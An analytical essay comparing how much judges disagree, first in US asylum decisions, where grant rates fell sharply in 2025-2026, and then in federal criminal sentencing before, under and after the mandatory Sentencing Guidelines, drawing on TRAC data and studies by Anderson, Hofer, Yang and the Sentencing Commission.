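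Trump appointed no immigration judges in fiscal 2025, so his appointees cannot have caused the fall in the asylum grant rate from 38.2% in August 2024 to 19.2% in August 2025. Dismissing lenient judges could have contributed, and a rough calculation shows by how much. Suppose a tenth of the judges had left by August 2025, and that they had decided a tenth of the claims and granted 85.5% of them, like the judges later fired in New York. The remaining judges would then have granted 33% in August 2024. Even with these assumptions, which favor a large effect, departures explain only about five of the 19 points. The other 14 must come from changes in how the remaining judges ruled or in the cases they heard.

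Many immigration judges were new by June 2026, but those appointed before Trump's return must also have been granting few asylum claims. If these earlier appointees made 43% of that month's decisions, matching their share of the bench, they granted at most 13% of claims, even if the new judges granted none. If the new judges granted 6%, the earlier appointees granted about 5%. The 43% is a guess, because TRAC's report does not separate June's decisions by when the judges were appointed, but the two groups were probably ruling in much the same way.

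### Changes in the cases

A judge's grant rate can fall even if the judge decides cases the same way as before, because weaker claims are reaching a decision. Under Biden, government lawyers often agreed to put a case on hold when the applicant had no criminal record but might not qualify for asylum. *Philadelphia’s immigration court now rejects three in four asylum cases under Trump* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025) quotes a Philadelphia lawyer as saying, "Every case is going forward now." EOIR's figures fit this account, since the number of asylum applications that courts closed without deciding fell from 145,670 in fiscal 2024 to 78,107 in fiscal 2025.

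The Philadelphia immigration court denied 61% of 513 asylum claims in Biden's last seven months in office and 74% of 1,059 claims in Trump's first seven. Because the court decided about twice as many claims in the second period, the number it did not deny rose from about 200 to about 275, even though their share fell.

New claims had also risen, from 89,733 in fiscal 2021 to about 910,000 in fiscal 2024, according to EOIR's *Total Asylum Applications* (2026). The Asylumist, who opposes the administration's policies, and the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration, agree that many people admitted under Biden had weak claims and that these claims lowered the grant rate.

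A change in applicants' nationalities cannot explain the 5.5% grant rate in June 2026. Among countries with at least 100 decisions in fiscal 2024, the Dominican Republic had the lowest grant rate, at 11.0%, according to TRAC figures reprinted in Punjab Outlook's *Asylum Grant Rates Decline by a Third*. Even if every applicant in June 2026 had been Dominican, the 2024 rate would have produced twice as many grants.

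The grant rate also fell steeply within single nationalities. Nepalis won 80% of the cases that ended in a grant or denial in fiscal 2024, 49% in 2025 and 11% in 2026. Their total number of outcomes fell from 701 to 583, so a rise in cases did not cause the drop. Nepalis who arrived later may have had weaker claims, but it would take an extraordinary change to explain a fall that large.

Detention also affects denial rates, because detained applicants have months rather than years to gather evidence. Since fiscal 2000, Philadelphia's court has denied about 99% of applicants in custody and 58% of those never detained. If those rates had stayed the same, though, the court would reach a 94% denial rate only if nearly nine in ten applicants were in custody.

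Many applicants now lose without a hearing because they do not come to court. Judges ordered the removal of 19,068 absent asylum applicants in fiscal 2024, 50,151 in fiscal 2025 and 21,086 in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to EOIR's *Asylum Applicant In Absentia Removal Orders* (2026). La Opinión's *Nueva York cierra la puerta a las solicitudes de asilo* (2026) reports that some applicants are in detention and others fear arrest at the courthouse. In New York, judges decided 23% of fiscal 2026 claims in the applicant's absence, compared with about 1% from 2001 to 2024. New York's denial rate in fiscal 2026 was 92%. If that figure includes the absent applicants and all of them lost, excluding them raises the share who won from 8% to only about 10%.

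Changes in the cases could explain a good part of the fall in the grant rate in fiscal 2025, when courts decided many more claims and the number of grants fell little, if at all. They are a much weaker explanation for fiscal 2026.

### Changes in the law and the evidence

The Asylumist attributes most of the increase in denials to two rules for people who arrived at the Mexican border. A Biden rule barred most people who arrived between May 2023 and May 2025 from asylum if they had not booked an appointment through a phone app. The Trump administration added agreements that let judges order applicants sent to a third country, and applied them to people who arrived as far back as November 2019. Under both rules, judges can deny asylum without hearing the merits of the claim.

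No published data separate these denials from the rest, so The Asylumist's ranking of causes is based on experience. The ranking is plausible, and the Biden rule may help explain why grants were already falling in 2024. The rule also makes the figures for the judges who stayed harder to interpret, because a judge who merely obeys such a rule appears in the statistics to have become stricter. A federal court struck down the Biden rule in 2026. The Supreme Court is due to review deportations to third countries in December 2026, according to NPR's *Trump effectively ended asylum* (2026).

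The Board of Immigration Appeals, now made up almost entirely of Trump appointees, has issued a record number of precedents, which bind immigration judges. About a third of them limit asylum or change how judges must interpret asylum law, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration has undercut the U.S. asylum program* (2026). Some make claims based on gender or political opinion harder to win.

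The evidence has also changed. The State Department wrote reports on Honduras and three other countries for use in immigration courts. According to AP's *State Department reports downplay the dangers in countries*, one report calls the Honduran region of Gracias a Dios "a low-crime, functioning department", while the State Department's travel advice warns Americans about murder and armed robbery there. A judge who relies on such a report could deny a claim they would have granted on fuller evidence.

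Judges may also fear for their jobs. Arwen Swink, whom the administration dismissed from the San Francisco court, told NPR that the firings pressure every remaining judge to apply the law as the administration reads it. In Singh's *US asylum rates plunge to 7% under Trump, 'activist' judges replaced*, Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council, an advocacy group, goes further and says that judges "have been told" they effectively cannot grant asylum. Grant rates cannot confirm that judges received such an order, because fear of dismissal would also lower them.

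### The government's account and its critics

The White House says it replaced "activist judges" who granted asylum at "sky-high rates" with professionals committed to enforcing the law. The Justice Department says the Biden administration had forced the courts into a "de facto amnesty". The White House compared a 7% grant rate with a rate of more than 50% under Biden, but omitted that the rate had fallen to 32% before he left office.

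Biden-era guidance, however, encouraged government lawyers to concede points in the applicant's favour and not to appeal when they lost, which probably raised the number of grants, as the Center for Immigration Studies' *Immigration Court No-Shows Increase as Backlog Falls and Asylum Denials Rise* argues. If so, the later fall in the grant rate does not by itself prove that judges are now denying valid claims.

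That argument does not justify using grant rates to choose which judges to dismiss, because a high grant rate alone does not show that a judge is too lenient. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* (2026) reports that the administration removed judges with high grant rates.

Reichlin-Melnick defends the earlier differences between judges, some of whom granted most cases while others denied most, as "what independent adjudication looks like". He is right that judges free of political control will differ somewhat, but that does not justify gaps as wide as Miami's. Legomsky's warning about uniformity achieved by reducing judges' independence fits the events of 2025 and 2026 better than a defence of the earlier gaps does.

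### Whether the gaps between judges narrowed

In TRAC's November 2025 figures, judges' asylum grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York, about as widely as a year earlier. These figures combine six years of rulings, most of them from before 2025, so a judge who granted 90% of claims until 2024 and almost none afterwards would still look lenient. TRAC's August 2026 report does not give the gap between judges for fiscal 2026 alone.

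Differences between cities in asylum denial rates have almost certainly shrunk. From 2001 to 2024, New York's courts denied 31% of claims and Houston's denied 88%. New York's rate was 92% in fiscal 2026, so no other city's rate could have been more than eight points higher.

Gaps between judges in the same court have probably narrowed too, because a national grant rate of 5.5% leaves little room for them. When judges granted 38.2% of claims, two judges picked at random from a large bench could have disagreed on up to 47% of the same claims. At 5.5%, the maximum is about 10%. Judges who granted one claim in eighteen at random would reach that maximum, even though their grant rates would be nearly identical over enough cases.

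A narrow gap between judges when 94% of claims are denied therefore does not show that they are applying the law better. The gap would be just as narrow if nearly all the claims were bad, as the administration maintains, or if judges were turning away people who qualify. To find out which is happening, someone would have to check the rulings themselves, for example by having several independent judges decide the same files.

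Comparisons between judges depend on random assignment, so they may also become less reliable if officials choose who hears a case. According to UA.News' *Lawyers report accelerated US asylum hearings*, lawyers told The Guardian that courts were moving cases to judges in other states. One family of six had four days to prepare for a New Orleans hearing originally set for July 2028, and the court then transferred the case to a judge in Cleveland. The lawyers also said that selected judges were hearing some children's cases remotely.

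## Federal sentencing before and under mandatory guidelines

An asylum judge mostly grants or denies a claim, while a judge who sentences an offender also has to choose a number of months. In the 1980s, Congress tried to make federal sentences more consistent by binding judges to detailed rules. Many federal courts assign criminal cases at random, so researchers could compare how much judges differed before and after the change.

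### Judge Frankel's complaint

Before November 1987, a federal judge could base a sentence on almost any information and did not have to explain it. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999) point out in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* that appeal courts did not review sentences within the wide limits set by statute. For robbing a bank without a weapon, a judge could give anything from probation to 20 years. A parole board later decided when to release the prisoner, usually after one-third to two-thirds of the term.

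The best-known critic of this system was Marvin Frankel, a federal trial judge in Manhattan. In his 1973 book *Criminal Sentences: Law Without Order*, he called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable" in a society devoted to the rule of law. He had been on the bench for seven years, and *Time* reported that he included himself among the judges with the power to be arbitrary.

One of Frankel's examples was the sentencing of men who refused the draft. Some judges gave them the maximum term, while others gave almost no prison time to those who had broken the law on principle. Frankel's point did not depend on which group was right. Anderson and colleagues find the disagreement itself troubling, because each judge claims to speak for the same community, and conflicting sentences look like personal opinion. Frankel still wanted sentences to reflect the individual offender, but he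 objected to each judge deciding how much a given characteristic should count. He wanted a commission to set those weights for all judges.

### Fifty judges and the same files

Frankel's evidence was mostly anecdotal, so he helped to organise an experiment in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974), 50 trial judges read the same presentence reports, the files that probation officers write about an offender and the crime. These described 20 real defendants whose offences were typical of the federal courts. The judges received the reports by post over six weeks and sent back the sentences they would have given.

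In one case, the most lenient judge chose three years in prison and the harshest chose 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Differences of several years were common. The sentences in each case were spread over the whole range, so the differences did not come from a few eccentric judges. Judges with long experience were no more consistent than newer ones. Judges who had taken part in sentencing councils, where a judge discusses a case with two colleagues before deciding, were no more consistent than those who had not.

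Across the 20 defendants, most of the judges were about equally severe on average, but they disagreed about which defendants deserved longer terms. This kind of disagreement is called pattern noise, and Clancy and colleagues later found it with invented offenders too. A further analysis of their interviews suggests that the judges' aims were one reason for it. Judges who mainly wanted to deter crime or keep offenders off the streets gave terms at least ten months longer than judges with other aims.

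Because every judge read the same files, differences between the offenders cannot explain the spread. The experiment is less useful for estimating how much real sentences differed, because the judges saw no defendant, heard no lawyers and knew that nobody would go to prison. The instructions also left out parole. If two judges both wanted a man to serve four years, one might write down four years and the other 12, expecting the parole board to release him after a third of the term. A later reanalysis attributed much of the apparent disagreement to judges' different expectations about parole.

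Parole is unlikely to explain the most extreme case, however. If prisoners served at least a third of their terms, opposite assumptions about parole could make one judge's sentence at most three times as long as another's, but the twenty-year sentence was nearly seven times as long as the three-year one.

### How the guidelines produce a sentence

The sponsors of the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 included Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, and Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican. Liberals were mainly concerned about unequal treatment, while conservatives also thought judges were too lenient. The Act created the United States Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines and abolished parole for people sentenced under them. The guidelines applied to crimes committed after 1 November 1987 and bound judges until January 2005.

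The guidelines centre on a table with 43 rows for the seriousness of the offence and six columns for the offender's criminal record. Each of its 258 cells contains a sentencing range in months. The top of a range can exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is larger.

Suppose an unarmed man robs a bank of a few thousand dollars and quickly pleads guilty. Ten years earlier, he received a two-year prison sentence for another crime. Under the rules of the mid-1990s, the judge would work out his sentence as follows.

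| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Robbery | Level 20 |
| The victim was a bank | Add 2 levels |
| He accepted responsibility and pleaded guilty early | Subtract 3 levels |
| **Offence level** | **19** |
| One earlier prison sentence of more than 13 months | 3 points, which is category II |
| **Range for level 19 and category II** | **33 to 41 months** |

The judge can choose any sentence within that eight-month range. For the same robbery, a defendant with no criminal record would face 30 to 37 months, and one with the most extensive kind of record would face 63 to 78 months.

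Judges can leave the range in two situations. They can go below it if the prosecutor certifies that the defendant helped prosecute someone else. They can go above or below it if the case has an unusual feature that the Commission did not adequately consider, but they have to give reasons, and the side that loses out can appeal. In the mid-1990s, judges gave reductions for helping prosecutors in nearly 20% of cases and departed for unusual features in roughly another 10%.

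### Whether the gaps between judges narrowed

In its own 1991 evaluation, the Commission compared small groups of similar offenders sentenced before and under the guidelines. Among unarmed bank robbers with earlier convictions, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of sentence length shrank from 138 months to 26. The Commission had matched offenders on the factors that the guidelines treat as relevant, so Anderson and colleagues object that its result only confirms that judges' sentences were closer to the guidelines once the guidelines existed.

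Random assignment avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide which offenders are alike. Anderson and colleagues used 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between July 1981 and December 1993. Some clerks assigned cases by drawing judges' names from a shuffled deck of cards, and others by pulling envelopes from a spinning drum. The researchers left out offices where the mix of crimes differed too much between judges for assignment to have been random. They counted acquittals and dismissals as sentences of zero months, because clerks assign cases before anyone knows whether they will end in a conviction.

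Simply comparing the judges' average sentences would have exaggerated the gaps between them. When the researchers simulated offices of identical judges, using sentences from 1986 and 1987, chance alone produced gaps about four fifths as large as those they observed. They therefore used a statistical model that estimates how much judges differ after allowing for chance.

In 1986 and 1987, the expected difference between two judges in the same office was 4.9 months, or 17% of the average sentence of 29 months. From 1988 to 1993, it was 3.9 months, or 11% of an average of 35 months. The fall of about six percentage points has a margin of error of roughly four points either way. The difference shrank by about a third as a share of the average sentence, but by only a fifth in months, because sentences had become longer.

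The result barely changed when Anderson and colleagues adjusted for the growing share of drug cases. It was less certain when they followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, leaving out 1988 because courts were still adjusting to the guidelines. In that comparison, the expected difference fell only from 17% to 13%, a drop that could be due to chance. Other comparisons of the same judges showed larger drops.

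The guidelines may not be the only reason the gaps narrowed. The largest drop came between 1986–87 and 1988–89, but judges used the guidelines in only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989. Congress had also passed mandatory minimum sentences for drug offenders in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these contributed substantially.

The study also measured the sentences judges announced, not the time prisoners served. Before 1987, the parole board set release dates using its own table of offences and criminal records, which probably cancelled out some of the differences between judges. The Commission's evaluation is consistent with this. Announced sentences varied less under the guidelines in all eight groups of similar offenders, but the variation in the time they could expect to serve fell by a statistically significant amount in only three.

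### The judge's share, in months

Hofer and colleagues compared felony sentences from 1984–85 with sentences from 1994–95, when the guidelines were fully in force. They measured how much of the variance in sentences the judge's identity explained after accounting for the type of offence, whether the offender had a criminal record, and the city. Their most direct comparison follows 42 judges in nine cities who served in both periods. A broader comparison covers 41 cities, where many of the judges had changed.

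| Measure | Before the guidelines | Under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Nine cities: judge's share of variance | 2.32% | 1.24% |
| Nine cities: effect of a judge one standard deviation harsher, in standard deviations of sentence length | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Nine cities: the same effect in months | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 41 cities: judge's share of variance | 2.40% | 1.64% |
| 41 cities: effect of a judge one standard deviation harsher, in standard deviations of sentence length | 0.15 | 0.13 |
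| 41 cities: the same effect in months | 8.9 | 9.7 |

In the nine cities, the judge's share fell by nearly half, but the effect in standard deviations fell by only about a quarter because it is the square root of that share.

In the nine cities, that effect hardly fell when measured in months, because judges explained a smaller share of a larger variation in sentences. Dividing 7.9 months by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of about 52 months for sentences before the guidelines, and the same calculation gives about 68 months for the later period. In the 41 cities, the effect in months rose slightly.

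Hofer and colleagues call the guidelines a modest success, which is fair if the aim was to make the judge matter less than the crime and the criminal record. That judgment is harder to defend for a defendant who wants to know how many months a harsh judge would add to the sentence. A share of variance also depends on how much other factors vary. The measure used by Anderson and colleagues doesn't have this weakness, and it shows a small fall in the difference between judges, measured in months.

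Both teams found a relative fall in the differences between judges, and their agreement is more convincing because they had different connections to the guidelines. Two of the three researchers behind the variance study worked for the Sentencing Commission, while Kate Stith, one of the three behind the other study, had co-written *Fear of Judging*, a book critical of the guidelines.

Judges differ in more than their average severity, as the Second Circuit experiment had shown. Hofer and colleagues also measured how far a judge's relative severity depended on the type of crime, which is a form of pattern noise. Its share of the variance rose from 5.2% before the guidelines to 6.9% under them in the nine cities, but fell from 6.0% to 4.8% in the 41 cities. The study gives no clear evidence that the guidelines reduced pattern noise.

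The judge's share of the variance fell from 7.5% to 4.6% in drug cases, but rose from 5.9% to 10.4% in immigration cases and from 15.8% to 18.9% in robbery cases. Differences between cities grew, especially for drug crimes, where the city's share rose from 6.2% to 12.7%. Defendants are not randomly assigned to cities, so some of that growth may reflect differences in the kinds of drug cases each city handles. Hofer and colleagues suspect that local courts and prosecutors had also found different ways around drug sentences they thought too harsh.

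### Discretion in the prosecutor's office

When a judge has to follow a table, the sentence depends on the facts and charges that go into it. Prosecutors control many of those, so they can greatly affect the sentence. Suppose the bank robber in the earlier example had pointed a gun at the teller. Under the rules of the mid-1990s, the prosecutor could have handled the gun in several ways.

| Treatment of the gun | Sentencing range |
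|---|---|
| Both sides agree on an account of the robbery that leaves it out | 33 to 41 months |
| It counts as part of the robbery and adds five levels | 57 to 71 months |
| The prosecutor charges it as a separate crime, with five years to be served after the robbery sentence | 93 to 101 months |

The judge can still vary the sentence by eight to 14 months, but the prosecutor's decision whether to bring a separate gun charge can change it by five years. Prosecutors did not use this power consistently. According to Hofer and colleagues, they brought the charge in fewer than half of the cases where the facts seemed to justify it.

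Prosecutors also decide who receives credit for helping them. In 1994, 8.5% of defendants in Connecticut received a lower sentence for such help, compared with 49.3% in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. According to Anderson and colleagues, the police also gained influence, because the sentence for a drug crime depends heavily on the weight of the drugs, and an undercover agent can often decide how much to buy.

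Ilene Nagel, a former member of the Commission, and the law professor Stephen Schulhofer made the best estimate of how often lawyers bargained around the guidelines. After reviewing cases and interviewing participants in ten districts, they concluded that it happened in roughly 20% to 35% of cases that ended in a guilty plea. In a 1996 survey, 75% of trial judges said the prosecutor had the greatest influence on the final sentence, and 73% considered plea bargains a hidden source of disparity.

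Neither before-and-after study can rule out that differences between prosecutors replaced differences between judges. If harsh and lenient prosecutors appear equally often before every judge, the judges' average sentences will be similar however much the prosecutors differ. Nobody measured differences between prosecutors before 1987, so there is no baseline for showing that they grew. The evidence for a shift therefore comes mainly from how the rules work and from what judges and lawyers reported. It is strong evidence that prosecutors gained power, but weaker evidence that this made sentences more unequal.

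Defenders of the guidelines reply that the Commission foresaw this problem. A judge must count much of what the offender did, including conduct behind charges that the prosecutor dropped. The guidelines also include a standard sentence reduction for pleading guilty, so that defendants do not have to bargain for one. A judge can also reject a plea agreement that undermines the guidelines.

These safeguards help only if someone tells the judge what happened. They also cannot raise a sentence above the legal maximum for the crimes the defendant was convicted of, or add a gun charge that the prosecutor never brought. Prosecutors could bargain before 1987 too, but the judge and the parole board could then do more to offset an unfair bargain.

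### Treating unlike offenders alike

Some critics thought the guidelines had made sentences too uniform. For example, one of two people who commit the same fraud may be the only parent of small children. Before 1987, a judge could keep that parent out of prison. Under the guidelines, the judge had to show that the case was unusual enough to justify a sentence outside the range. In 1995, the federal judiciary's policy-making body also asked the Commission to reconsider drug-crime guidelines that it said depended almost entirely on the weight of the drugs, which can be a poor guide to how much blame each person deserves.

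A rule that every judge follows can also have very unequal effects. By statute, one gram of crack cocaine counted as much as 100 grams of powder. The Commission found no sufficient reason for this ratio and proposed to treat the two alike, but Congress rejected the change in 1995. The gap between the average sentences of black and white offenders grew after the guidelines took effect. According to the study that Hofer and colleagues consider the most sophisticated, this was largely because black offenders made up a larger share of those sentenced for drug trafficking, especially in crack.

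Sentences also became much longer, rising from an average of 24 months in 1982–83 to 38 months in 1992–93 in the offices that Anderson and colleagues studied. Critics could therefore argue that the guidelines had made judges more alike mainly by ruling out lenient sentences. The law professor Wright, reviewing *Fear of Judging*, wrote that many people had come to see Frankel's revolution as a "Reign of Terror".

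Defenders can blame Congress for much of this severity, since it passed the mandatory minimums and kept the crack ratio. That only partly excuses the Commission, which extended the drug weights in those statutes to cases the minimums did not cover. Defenders have a stronger reply about individual circumstances. Judges who are free to consider family ties may spare one parent and imprison another, and a childless offender guilty of the same crime may reasonably object to a longer sentence. Guidelines at least force lawmakers to decide openly whether having children should count, instead of leaving it to whichever judge hears the case.

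Hofer and colleagues add that the guidelines made sentencing more honest. Before 1987, a judge announced one sentence in court and a parole board later set a shorter one. Under the guidelines, prisoners served nearly all of the announced term, and time served varied no more among similar offenders than it had under the parole board.

In 1986, before any judge had used the guidelines, Frankel wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that the reform was "at worst" a considerable improvement over "the chaos of judicial discretion". But 73% of the trial judges who answered the 1996 survey said that mandatory guidelines were unnecessary.

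## Federal sentencing since the guidelines became advisory

The mandatory guidelines ended in January 2005 because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Booker* that they violated the right to a jury trial, not because of differences between judges. Under the guidelines, judges were finding facts that raised a binding range. In the bank robbery example, a judge's finding that the man had pointed a gun at the teller would raise his range by at least two years, even if he had not admitted it and no jury had considered it.

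A separate majority led by Justice Stephen Breyer made the guidelines "effectively advisory" rather than requiring juries to find such facts. Judges must still calculate the range and consider it, but they can choose a sentence outside it after weighing factors listed in a statute, including the offender's history and the need to avoid unwarranted disparities. The minimum sentences Congress had set by statute remained binding.

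Three Supreme Court decisions in 2007 determined how closely appeal courts would check federal sentences. In *Rita*, the Court allowed them to presume that a sentence within the guideline range was reasonable. In *Gall*, it barred them from presuming that a sentence outside the range was unreasonable, and told them to defer to the trial judge. In *Kimbrough*, it let judges sentence outside the range because they disagreed with the Sentencing Commission's policy, in that case the harsh treatment of crack cocaine. Yang calculates that appeal courts overturned or sent back sentences in 36% of appeals on these issues in 2006 and 26% in 2008.

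Congress had tightened the rules shortly before *Booker*, so researchers have four periods to compare. Until April 2003, appeal courts deferred to judges who departed from the range. Congress then passed the PROTECT Act, partly because it thought judges were too lenient with child sex offenders, and the Act made appeal courts examine departures afresh. *Booker* followed in January 2005, and *Gall* and *Kimbrough* in December 2007. These changes form an imperfect natural experiment because *Booker* applied to every federal judge at once, which left no comparison group under the old rules.

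### Ten judges in Boston

The legal scholar Ryan Scott studied 2,262 sentences by ten judges who served in Boston throughout 2001–2008. After *Booker*, according to Yang, the harsh judges' sentences averaged more than two years longer than the lenient judges' in cases without a mandatory minimum. Some judges went below the guideline range about 16% of the time, as they had before the decision, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%.

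The result for sentence length is less certain than it looks. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the judge's share of the variance rose from 1.4% before *Booker* to 8.0% after *Gall* and *Kimbrough* (taking square roots, from 0.12 to 0.28 standard deviations). But a small sample can produce a sizeable share by chance. If ten identical judges sentenced 200 people between them, differences between the judges would appear, on average, to explain about 4.5% of the variance. Yang points out that Scott's model for the last period was not statistically significant, and Scott also urged caution.

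Chance is a poor explanation for the split over the ranges. Even with only 50 cases each, two judges with the same underlying rate would almost never end up at 16% and 53%. However, Yang found that differences between judges grew more in Boston than in the average court.

### Matching judges to sentences nationwide

The Commission's public records describe each offence in detail but omit the judge, so Yang matched them with TRAC's records, which identify the judge but lack most of the detail. She matched records within each district by the month of sentencing, the type of crime, the prison and probation terms, the fine, and whether the case ended in a trial or a plea. She linked more than 90% of the cases from fiscal 2000 to 2009, or 636,063 in all, to a judge.

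Some courts let semi-retired judges choose what kinds of cases they hear, so Yang tested whether assignment was random. She checked whether defendants' sex, age, race, number of dependents or lack of a high school degree varied with the judge, and dropped the courthouses that failed this test. That left 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses. The test did not cover the seriousness of the crime, but she adjusted for that using the guidelines' offence levels and criminal history categories.

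The table shows how many months a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average added to a prison sentence, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Period | All cases | Cases without a mandatory minimum |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | 2.6 (2.0 to 3.5) | 1.6 (1.1 to 2.3) |
| May 2003 to January 2005, PROTECT Act | 4.0 (3.1 to 5.1) | 3.2 (2.6 to 3.9) |
| January 2005 to November 2007, after *Booker* | 4.7 (3.9 to 5.5) | 2.4 (1.9 to 3.0) |
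| December 2007 to September 2009, after *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | 5.3 (4.5 to 6.2) | 3.3 (2.8 to 3.9) |

These figures come from the 2013 working paper. The published version, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime* (Yang, 2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also reports that disparities doubled.

The doubling in the working paper is the change from the first period to the last. About half of it happened before *Booker*, when appeal courts were reviewing departures most strictly. If looser rules were driving the increase, one would expect the opposite. In cases without a mandatory minimum, judges differed about as much in the last period as under the PROTECT Act. The gaps in sentence length between judges therefore grew over the decade, but this is weak evidence that *Booker* caused the growth.

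How often judges sentenced outside the range is better evidence. Yang also measured how much judges differed in how often they went below it when the prosecutor had not asked for a reduction for the defendant's help to the government. The standard deviation between judges was 4.3 percentage points in the first period, 3.2 under the PROTECT Act, 5.9 after *Booker* and 7.4 after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. The differences shrank when Congress tightened review and grew when the Supreme Court loosened it. Part of the growth may reflect more frequent use of such sentences, because judges' rates can't differ much when they are all very low, as with asylum grants.

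If judges' severity follows a bell curve, as Yang assumes, a standard deviation of 5.3 months means that two judges picked at random differ by about six months on average, or 1.13 standard deviations. In a courthouse with ten judges, the harshest and the most lenient would typically be about 16 months apart. Anderson and colleagues estimated a smaller average difference between two judges, 4.9 months, for 1986 and 1987. This does not show that disparity is now worse than before the guidelines, because their figure includes acquittals and dismissals, while Yang's covers only people who went to prison.

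### Charges that follow the judge

About a third of cases involved a mandatory minimum. Excluding these cases reduces the effect of a harsher judge in the last period from 5.3 to 3.3 months. Yang sees this as a sign that prosecutors contribute to the differences between judges.

The share of cases with mandatory minimums differed between judges in the same courthouse, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points in the first period and 3.5 in the last. The shares would be about the same if prosecutors settled the charges before they knew the judge. Prosecutors can file a new indictment with heavier charges after the clerk has assigned the case. Patrick Fitzgerald, then the chief federal prosecutor in Chicago, told the Commission in 2009 that prosecutors were far less willing to forgo a mandatory minimum when they expected a sentence well below the guidelines. Yang concludes in the published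 article that prosecutors appear to choose charges with mandatory minimums partly based on who the judge is.

The drop from 5.3 months to 3.3 probably overstates how much prosecutors contribute to the gap. Cases with mandatory minimums tend to carry longer sentences, so removing them would shrink a gap measured in months even if prosecutors treated every judge alike. Removing them may also undo the balance that random assignment creates between judges' caseloads. If prosecutors add charges with mandatory minimums mainly when they draw a lenient judge, that judge's remaining cases will be less serious than a colleague's.

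### Thirty cities between 2005 and 2017

The longest study of the advisory period is the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019), which covers 143,589 sentences by 413 judges in 30 cities. The Commission calculated the percentage difference between each sentence and the bottom of the guideline range. For example, a 39-month sentence is 38.1% below a 63-month minimum. It then averaged these percentages for each judge with at least 50 cases in a period and compared that average with the city's.

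Being assigned more drug or gun cases affects a judge's result on this measure less than it affects the judge's average sentence length. The Commission also left out cases where the judge had little choice, such as those in which a mandatory minimum equalled or exceeded the guideline minimum. This removed many of the cases in which prosecutors could have limited the judge's choice of sentence.

| Period | Gap between a city's harshest and most lenient judge, average of 30 cities | Standard deviation between judges, average of 27 cities |
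|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to December 2007 | 18.2 points | 5.8 points |
| December 2007 to September 2011 | 23.7 points | 7.7 points |
| October 2011 to September 2017 | 27.6 points | 8.3 points |

The gap widened between the first and last periods in 25 of the 30 cities. The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2019) also concluded that growth slowed after 2011. The slowdown is clearest in the standard deviation, which rose by about a third between the first two periods but by only 8% between the last two. The gap between extremes kept growing faster, perhaps partly because more judges qualified for the longer final period. In Chicago, for example, the gap rose from 42.7 to 49.5 points as the number of judges went from 22 to 24, while the standard deviation fell from 11.0 to 10.6.

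The study's data begin on the day *Booker* was decided, so they do not cover the period of mandatory guidelines and cannot be used to measure the decision's effect. They do show that sentencing differences between judges grew after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, as Yang also found.

Philadelphia had the widest gap between judges in the last period, at 63.8 points, and Oklahoma City the narrowest, at 6.9. Oklahoma City's judges moved further below the guidelines, but by similar amounts. Their average sentence went from 0.7% below the guideline minimum in the first period to 19.3% below it in the last, while the gap between them fell from 32.1 points to 6.9. The gap also narrowed in Boston, where Scott had found a large increase. The two results are compatible because Scott's comparison started before *Booker* and the Commission's started after it.

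Some press coverage misread the Philadelphia figure. Ankney wrote in *If You're Unlucky or Black, Your Prison Sentence Could Be 63 Percent Longer* that some Philadelphia judges gave sentences "63 percent longer than their colleagues for identical crimes". The figure is a 63.8 percentage point difference between the harshest judge and the most lenient one, whose cases were similar on average, not identical.

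The wording also misstates the size of the difference. In an example from the U.S. Sentencing Commission, one judge averages 10% above a guideline minimum of 60 months and another averages 40% below it, so they give sentences of 66 and 36 months. Their averages are 50 percentage points apart, but the first sentence is 83% longer than the second. A gap of 63.8 points would mean the harshest judge's sentences were 63.8% longer only if the most lenient judge averaged exactly the guideline minimum. That judge probably averaged less, since judges in the study went below the guideline range nearly 21 times as often as above it, so the harshest judge's sentences were probably more than 63.8% longer.

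TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compares the median prison sentences of 873 judges in 159 courthouses over the five years to December 2020. In half the courthouses, the highest and lowest medians were at least 16 months apart. The gap was zero in seven courthouses and more than 60 months in five. Philadelphia again had the widest gap among the large courthouses, where the medians of its 23 judges ranged from zero to 64 months.

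TRAC did not adjust for chance or leave out mandatory minimums, so its gaps cannot be compared with Yang's or the Commission's. It found much the same pattern as in its first national study almost a decade earlier, with more agreement in some courthouses and less in others. That similarity fits the slowdown after 2011.

### Whether the added variation reflects the offenders

Many lawyers and judges think *Booker* improved sentencing. Amy Baron-Evans and Kate Stith, who had earlier helped measure the effect of the mandatory guidelines, argued in 2012 that it had improved the "quality, transparency, and rationality" of the system, as Yang reports. In a 2010 survey by the Commission, 75% of federal trial judges said that advisory guidelines best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the mandatory ones. Judges would probably like having more discretion, so the survey provides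 little evidence of whether they use it consistently.

Defenders of advisory guidelines also argue that some of the new variation comes from differences between offenders that the old rules ignored. Thomas Hillier and Baron-Evans, quoted in the Washington Sentencing Guidelines Commission's *Judicial Discretion Lit Review*, wrote that judges who reject bad guidelines "are moving toward treating similar defendants similarly and different defendants differently".

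Random assignment rules out the simplest version of this argument. If every judge gave the same weight to, say, being the only parent of small children, sentences would vary more within each judge's caseload. The judges' average sentences would still be similar, because each judge would receive about the same share of single parents. The averages would differ only if judges responded differently to the same kinds of offender.

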